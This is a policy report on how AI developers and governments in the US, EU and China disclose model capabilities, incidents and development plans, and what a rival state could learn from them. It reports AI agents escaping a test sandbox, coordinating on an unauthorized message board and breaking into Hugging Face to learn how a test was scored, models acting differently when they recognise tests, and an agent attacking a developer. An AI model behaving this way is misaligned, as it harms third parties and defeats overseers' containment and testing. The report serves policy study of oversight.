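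Developers sometimes report that a model has reached a capability threshold instead of giving its score. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A threshold like this is easier to understand than a percentage, but OpenAI chose the definition and can change it, and other companies use different ones.

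Some models show signs of knowing that they are being tested, a problem weapons inspectors never had. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes remarked that a situation looked like a test. If a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, or hides some of its skill, even an honest developer will report the wrong result.

As with New START's rule for bombers, a crude measure might be enough if Washington and Beijing both applied it in the same way. The two governments could agree on one test, one set of tools and a fixed number of attempts. But a developer that knew the test in advance could train its model to do well or badly on it, and the governments would need a new test each time models mastered the old one.

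### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

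The law also covers a developer's internal use of a model, before or without release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The public, and therefore a rival state, has no right to see these summaries. In its public documents, a company may black out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It should describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A foreign reader might learn something from a gap in a section on hacking.

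New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and will create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Both states also have rules on reporting incidents.

In Europe the regulator receives much more information than the public does. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally before putting the model on the European market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes test results and random samples of the model's output. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act also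 requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, so the Commission can learn of a model before its release. The Commission keeps a public list of models in this class, though it can leave out confidential information.

These laws do well on two of the five tests: they require companies to report, and a company that files nothing or lies can face a penalty. A rival may therefore trust a summary under SB 53 slightly more than a press release. But companies can choose which tests to run on their models, and the most detailed information goes to officials who have no duty to share it with Beijing.

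### Testing by the US government

The federal government learns about capabilities mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) describes how these allow CAISI to test models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found vulnerabilities that the companies then fixed.

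Four weeks later President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave intelligence officials a larger role. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which they and the government choose together. All of this is voluntary, and the order does not authorize any licensing requirement.

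An earlier draft would have set the period at 90 days. Companies reportedly feared that this would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing (The Washington Times, 2026). It is not clear that the shorter period resolved the concern about sharing models. The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In late September, AI executives also agreed with Trump on voluntary safety standards that include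 independent audits (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Under this arrangement, Washington could learn a lot about American models while Beijing learns almost nothing. Under New START, Russian officials knew exactly how American officials counted a warhead. Chinese officials don't know how the NSA measures a model's hacking ability or what threshold it uses, and the order does not require the government to announce which models have crossed that threshold.

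### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies publish less than American ones about the dangers of their models. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries and found that 60 percent of the American firms, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or customers. However, the summary does not name the firms or define "detailed". The publisher, AI Imperative 2030, is a project of the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, and exists to argue that the United States must win the AI race. The review also covered reports of threats and harms, which overlap only partly with tests of capability.

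Some Chinese organizations had published work on safety before the review came out. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory tested a range of models against it. That September, DeepSeek included safety tests with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model. Neither amounts to the system cards that American companies issue with each major model.

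Under Chinese rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public and could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the government. Carvao notes that this system is closely tied to information control. A company could comply without testing how well its model can hack, and the rules do not cover models that the public cannot use.

Chinese developers do, however, publish many of the models themselves. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download the model and test it. American officials can therefore evaluate a model such as DeepSeek V4 without DeepSeek's help. These tests are better evidence about a released model than a system card is. But they provide no evidence about a stronger model that the company has not released, and American analysts would have no system card from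 which to learn that one existed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of software without human help. It did not put the model on general sale. A month later, according to Geopolitechs, only Anthropic's researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security researchers had access. Anthropic also withheld details of most of the vulnerabilities because the software's makers had not yet fixed them.

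The announcement gave foreign governments a general idea of what the model could do. They could not check most of it, but they had some reason to believe it, because Anthropic was giving up sales by restricting the model. Fearon argued that a statement is more convincing when the sender has to give something up to make it. Anthropic may have given up less than it appeared to, though, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a model as too powerful to release is good advertising. Foreign analysts could also look for other evidence, such as an unusual number of security fixes from the companies whose software the model had examined.

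The Chinese government appears to have taken Mythos seriously. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, Martin reported. Chen wrote that some countries and organizations could now find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

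Chinese experts were less sure about American motives. According to Geopolitechs, some believed the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. Others worried that joint testing would be used to spy on Chinese companies. These experts could accept that Mythos was powerful and still distrust an American offer to discuss it. Beijing was most worried about the list of flaws Anthropic had left out, because an American company knew about flaws that Chinese operators might not.

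### The cryptography statement

Anthropic was more open about some of Mythos Preview's later work. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) describes how researchers used the model to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code. The AES result was harder to check.

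That autumn's findings concerned encryption that people rely on. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Everyone else learned of the findings in stages:

- **2 December:** The NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, which it called a "significant threat", as reported in The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.
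- **3 December:** The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Chinese readers learned of the American warning the same day from the Beijing Daily, in 北京日报's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026).
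- **5 December:** The two companies confirmed their role in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

Neither the companies nor the governments named the algorithms or disclosed whether the findings broke them completely or only weakened them somewhat. Without these details, rumors spread, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

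A Chinese cryptographer could still work out a good deal. The statement ruled out the new US standards, which left the older algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of encryption. He may only have been urging caution, but his advice suggests where to look. Two companies had made such discoveries separately, so a third group with a strong enough model might too. The cryptographer would also know that both companies had models beyond those in their published system cards.

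The companies said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Withholding the methods makes it harder for others to repeat the work. A side effect of withholding the dates is that Chinese officials cannot tell how long the NSA has known about the weaknesses, or rule out that it has used them to read Chinese messages. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American networks, so an official who plans for the worst would assume it has done so.

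American officials had a similar problem with Chinese research that week. Researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposals for new Chinese encryption standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). A model from Z.ai helped find 56 of the 63. The proposals were all experimental, so publishing the flaws endangered nobody. But a Chinese laboratory that found a weakness in encryption already in use would have the same reasons to keep quiet as Anthropic and OpenAI, so American officials cannot conclude from silence that no Chinese model has found one.

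## What incident-reporting rules bring to light

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability can usually decide how much to tell anyone, but it may have less choice after an accident. California, New York, the European Union and China all require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. Some of these rules cover frontier AI, and others cover computer networks in general. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to protect the public at home, but they also affect what a government could tell a rival.

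### The parts of a rule

If thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model, whether the authorities hear about it depends first on whether the reporting rule defines model theft as an incident. Even if it does, the rule may require a report only when a further condition is met, such as someone being hurt. The rule then sets a deadline, names a recipient and limits who else may see the report. It may also penalize a company that fails to report.

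In California the company might have nothing to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
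- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

A theft that has not yet hurt anyone therefore does not have to be reported. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, printed as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four definitions.

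The EU might hear of a theft of model weights within five days. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice counts the removal of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a thief or the model itself is responsible. However, the Code uses the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could argue that a theft without such an outcome is not a serious incident.

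China has no incident law specifically for frontier models. Its main reporting rules are measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 2025, that apply to operators of computer networks. They grade incidents by damage, such as the number of people whose data leaked or the money lost, and operators must report those above the lowest grade. If a model deceived its engineers but damaged no network, the measures would not apply. The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 organizes the government's response and lists AI security among the dangers officials should prepare for, but it does not specify which events developers should report. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by a Geneva security institute, states that China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents,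 but gives no deadline.

| Part | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code | China: cybersecurity measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious harm, disruption or breach of rights; the Code also lists cybersecurity breaches | Damage to networks, data or services |
| Trigger | Injury or other harm, except for deception | The same | Harm linked to the model, or reasonable suspicion of a link | Damage above the lowest grade |
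| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Cyberspace, police or sector authorities |
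| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Confidential under the AI Act | No public access provided |
| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Heavier punishment if silence causes serious harm |
| Foreign governments | Not among the listed recipients | "Other governmental entities", not defined | Possible under a confidentiality agreement | No provision |

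The deadlines start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by putting off a firm conclusion. Under the EU Code, the period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

The reports differ even more in content. A California report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the model was being used internally. A report under the EU Code covers the harm, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and a root-cause analysis. The company updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The report also covers any related pattern of near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious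 incident could have happened but did not. A company must include near misses only when it reports a serious incident. Neither California nor New York requires companies to report them.

In both states, every developer of a frontier model has to report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers and are small for companies of that size. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million per violation in California.

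The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. Its deadlines range from two to 15 days (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*). The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) keeps the two duties separate and does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models.

### Who may pass a report abroad

California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. The list does not include foreign governments, so a Californian report could reach the Chinese government only if the US federal government chose to forward it. New York's wording is looser, allowing its office to share reports with "other governmental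 entities" at its discretion. The law does not limit these to American entities, though nothing in the text suggests that lawmakers were thinking of foreign governments.

Only the European Union expressly provides for sharing information with foreign authorities. Article 78 of its AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if this is necessary and they have a confidentiality agreement with those regulators. The EU could make such an agreement with the United States, China or both, but it is not obliged to. A company might also write a more guarded report if it expected foreign regulators to read it.

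China's measures do not mention foreign governments. A separate Chinese rule from 2021 forbids sharing information about undisclosed software flaws with organizations or individuals abroad, except the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's model escaped through such a flaw, the company itself could not legally explain the flaw to American officials.

Rival states will eventually see some incident totals. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's must do the same from January 2028. Both must leave out anything that would compromise US national security. A Chinese analyst could learn from these summaries that developers had reported, say, three incidents, but perhaps not which company or model was involved.

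### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules like these would catch the incidents that matter. They drew on existing AI laws and on rules for disease, finance and nuclear safety to build a model procedure, then ran ten documented incidents through it. The procedure has eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
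2. Is the incident outside the rule's scope, as military uses often are?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of weights or loss of the developer's control? If so, it escalates at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
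7. Has it done permanent damage with effects in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a flaw that others may share?

An incident can then escalate, which requires countries to coordinate a response. It can lead to an alert, which calls for sharing information, or the assessor can discard it.

Five incidents escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude, sexualized images that users made with the Grok model at up to 6,700 an hour, psychological harm among chatbot users, a series of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and a related effort to fill AI training data with propaganda. Two others led to alerts: researchers found an exposed database of login data on a platform for AI agents, and an agent publicly attacked a software developer who had rejected its work.

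The assessors excluded the remaining three incidents. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, which they excluded because AI had not caused the attack. The last was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, which was outside the scope. Rival governments might care a great deal about an incident like this, but a civilian reporting rule will usually not cover it.

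Three of the five escalated cases also involved groups linked to China or Russia. A procedure that calls for international coordination makes sense when an accident threatens everyone, but in an espionage case the government receiving the warning may be the one responsible, and it will probably read the warning as an accusation. A rule for reporting incidents between rival states would work better if it separated accidents from attacks.

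The test is better evidence of where rules can fail than of how often they do. The team chose the incidents and judged the results of its own procedure, with no independent answer to check them against, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Some results were also close. In the paper, the Grok and psychological-harm cases escalate because of their combined severity, but neither reached the required level in any single category of harm.

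### Four faults in the rules

Gomez and colleagues found four design faults, and the first matters most between rivals. Many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, but developers often see a danger without seeing the damage it causes. A developer may know that thieves took its model's weights but not what they did with them, and the people who later investigate a poisoning or a blackout may not know that a stolen model was involved. If both wait until they can connect the theft to the harm, neither will report. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm when there is little time to act, severe and permanent damage is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. Health officials already do this with smallpox, where a single case triggers a report.

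The second fault is that rules judge incidents one at a time. Millions of fake images may do great harm even if each does only modest harm, yet SB 53 does not provide for adding related incidents together. EU rules for banks do require firms to combine computer failures that share a cause.

Third, some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether a model has led to an infringement of fundamental rights, which the AI Act counts as serious. California's figures for catastrophic risk (50 people or $1 billion) are clear but leave out much serious harm. The bank rules again fall between the two, using several measures such as whether a failure affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted over 24 hours.

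The fourth fault is that the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, while some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Under such rules, this could count as a permanent emergency or go unreported. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting unusual changes in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud. This fault matters less between the United States and China, since neither is likely to mistake harm to the other's chatbot users for an attack.

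Under SB 53, a developer must report a theft of model weights if it causes death or bodily injury. The paper also lists property damage, but that wording comes from the part of the law that protects whistleblowers, and the definition that applies to developers' reports leaves it out. If thieves used a stolen model to wreck a factory's computers but injured nobody, the developer would not have to report the theft unless the damage amounted to a catastrophe. A single injury is enough to require a report if a developer loses control of a model, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion do not apply to every incident.

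The GCSP piece also makes the law sound broader than it is. It lists the theft of model weights among the incidents that California requires companies to report, but doesn't mention that a theft must be reported only if it leads to an injury. A rival that relied on such a summary might take an absence of reports to mean that no model had been stolen from an American developer, when the law had not required anyone to report the theft.

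### Reporting a broken safety claim

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a reporting rule that could apply before any serious harm occurs. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The case might include the claim that the model can't help someone without expert training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident. If an amateur used the model to break into a small business, the developer would have to report the break-in even if the damage was trivial.

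The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could help contain the incident and examine the model, then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega models these steps on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

The scheme depends on the quality of the safety case, because a developer that makes vague claims will rarely have to report that one has failed. Ortega applies the scheme only to models that the public can use, though he notes that safety cases could in principle also cover internal use. The scheme's purpose could make the reports harder to share abroad, because an agency that collects them as evidence of threats to national security would have strong reasons to classify them, especially those that describe an unfixed weakness in an American model.

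### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model for internal research. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It wrote in its technical report that agents running on the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company described this as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test.

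Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the research organization Redwood Research investigated an attack involving AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

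The main events came in this order:

- **May:** Agents at OpenAI began communicating with one another in ways the company had not expected.
- **Early July:** Agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage.
- **July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI detected their unexpected behavior and investigated.
- **July:** OpenAI and another developer published accounts of agents acting against real systems during tests, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.
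- **26 August:** METR published its findings.
- **By mid-October:** The European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, citing Euronews.
- **16 November:** California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considered the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.
- **4 December:** Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

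OpenAI may have told officials in California or the EU before it told the public. Outsiders might not know, because both jurisdictions keep incident reports confidential.

There have been other incidents like this one. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorized action in ten of its own test runs.

### Which rules applied

SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in only if someone was injured, the damage amounted to a catastrophe, or its agents had deceived the company. There is a good case that the agents did deceive it, since they were supposed to be isolated but organized themselves on a hidden message board. The exception for tests covers only those designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. But the company could answer that the agents merely used a channel left open to them, or that the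 episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The company makes this judgment first, just as a state that has a nuclear accident first decides whether the release is significant. New York's law would raise the same questions, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

The EU Code fits the break-in better. It lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI, which has signed the Code, would have had five days to report the break-in after learning that its models were involved. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and the internal research model did much of the hacking. The exemption would be harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already released it in Europe. The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which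 supports a broader reading of the act. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, after the break-in.

None of these rules clearly covered the events of May and early July, which were near misses inside one company and the best warning of what followed. Under the procedure of Gomez and colleagues, those events might have led to an alert, and the break-in itself would have been escalated at once as a loss of the developer's control. As written, Ortega's scheme would not have covered the near misses or the break-in. OpenAI would have had to notify the government in May if the scheme had covered internal use and the company had claimed that its test environment could contain its agents.

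### When Beijing could have known

Chinese officials could have read about the break-in in July, when OpenAI published its account, and in more detail in August, when METR published its investigation in Chinese and English. Hugging Face used Z.ai's model to contain the break-in, but this did not necessarily alert anyone in China sooner, because a developer does not learn what people do with a model they have downloaded.

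In this case, a voluntary publication gave Beijing far more than any reporting law would have, because the legal routes were slower or closed. A report to California could have reached Beijing only through Washington, and the two governments did not agree to set up their alert channel until September. Brussels could have shared a report with a Chinese regulator only under a confidentiality agreement. California's first yearly summary was still months away.

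This worked partly because the victim was an American company that could give its own account, and OpenAI had little hope of keeping the matter quiet. It also worked because no Chinese system was affected. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network, the hospital would have had to tell the Chinese authorities within hours if the damage was serious, and possibly within one hour if it counted as critical infrastructure. Even if OpenAI had met the EU's five-day limit, its explanation that the break-in was an accident might have come after Chinese officials had decided how to respond.

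A foreign government would also have to decide whether to believe the explanation. METR's investigation is better evidence than OpenAI's account, because METR had its own reputation to protect. But METR is an American organization that investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, so a suspicious official in Beijing might not consider it independent.

### Blame and penalties

California's lawsuit raises an old question in safety reporting about whether people will report their mistakes if the reports can later be used against them. Aviation largely protects people who report. Gomez and colleagues note that international rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. In the United States, NASA has also run a confidential reporting system since 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case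 involves a crime or an accident. The authorities give up some punishments in exchange for learning about dangers that radar would not have detected.

The same argument applies to OpenAI's warning signs in May. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read a report may write less, or call the event an outage. The Frontier Model Forum warns, for similar reasons, that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. Under the EU Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which offers a little reassurance. SB 53 bars employers from retaliating against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but neither it nor the RAISE Act protects a company from being sued over an incident it reports.

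One objection is that companies ignore reporting duties that carry no penalty. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 "middle powers", places such as Brazil, Kenya and the EU that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. They counted 27 provisions on reporting incidents, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. Only 22 percent of all the provisions they studied, on reporting and other subjects, were in binding law. Their survey covers what the rules contain, so it can't show how often companies disobey them. But Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold almost all the early evidence of most AI incidents and have the least reason to report it. A controller may notice when a pilot flies too low, but there may be no outside witness when an agent misbehaves in a company's own test environment.

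A law can protect people who make honest mistakes and still punish concealment. China's cybersecurity measures already do some of this. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none, while one whose delay or lies led to serious harm faces a heavier penalty. California lawmakers could keep near-miss reports out of lawsuits and raise the fine for hiding a serious incident. That would bring more warnings to the state government, but the state could still share them with a foreign government only through Washington.

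## What could be disclosed about development plans

Besides reports of past incidents, a government that fears falling behind wants to know what its rival will build next. A developer's plan has four main parts: how much computing capacity it will have, which models it will train, how it will use unreleased models, and how much of its research AI will do.

| Part of the plan | Who knows it | Can outsiders observe it? | How fast it goes out of date |
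|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | The data center's owner, its suppliers and the developers that rent it | Largely, at big sites | Within months, though new buildings take about two years |
| Planned training runs | The developer's leaders and researchers, and partly its cloud provider | Hardly | Within weeks, because a developer can postpone, enlarge or stop a run |
| Internal use of unreleased models | The developer's staff | Only through leaks or the developer's own publications | Within days, because a developer can give a model new work at once |
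| Share of AI research done by AI | The developer, if it keeps good records | No | With each new model |

The share of research done by AI is hard even to define. If AI writes 90 percent of a company's code but people choose every experiment, the share is 90 percent measured by code and zero measured by decisions. Two developers could therefore report honestly and still give figures that a rival can't compare.

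### What satellites can show

Computing capacity is the easiest part of a development plan to estimate from outside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

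Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary servers, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power the computers inside can use. One zone of the Horinger site had few cooling towers, and they left it out. The four remaining buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three appeared to be running, based partly on colored ghosts in the satellite images that suggested the cooling tower fans were turning.

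Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The total was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the finding that it is far behind holds across that range.

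Construction also gives advance warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first AI building opened in June 2025. In August 2026 only one new building was under construction, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028, bringing the site to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. An American analyst can therefore see much of the site's growth more than a year ahead without help from Huawei.

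These estimates are incomplete and imprecise. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the share could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 79 percent. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the group's cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, although its results were much closer where Epoch AI could compare them with other figures. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above. Epoch AI also found that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a three-month-old figure for the largest site may be about a quarter too low.

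Satellite images can nevertheless reveal errors in what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared public statements with images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found that they did not always match. It concluded that analysts can't rely on company statements and building permits alone.

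### What a building does not reveal

A developer can use the same chips to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments, and can switch between these uses without any change visible to satellites. If a company reassigned half of its chips from customers to an unreleased model for AI research, the building would look the same. Analysts often don't know whose work a data center is doing, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud companies and the terms for individual sites are often secret.

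An analyst also can't tell from a building how efficiently a developer uses its chips. Suppose two companies each use 10²⁷ operations for a training run, but one has a method that needs only a third as many operations for the same result. Even an analyst who knew both buildings perfectly would judge the companies equal, although the more efficient company's model will be as good as one its competitor could make with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Researchers call this adjusted figure effective compute.

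This problem will grow if AI takes over more of the research, since methods could then improve faster than new buildings go up. A Chinese official who saw no new construction in Tennessee could be wrong to infer that American progress was slow, and American analysts could make the same mistake about China if Horinger's 7 percent reassured them.

### The reports Washington planned to collect

The United States once tried to get such information from developers by law. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report current and planned training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Anyone with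 a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. Washington would have learned about some Chinese training runs this way without asking Beijing.

The department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed regular reports in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would trigger a notice, as would a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The department thought between zero and 15 companies met either condition at the time.

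Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each would cover plans for the next six months. The department would then send questions about training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once would have to write to the department in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report, so officials would notice if it stopped.

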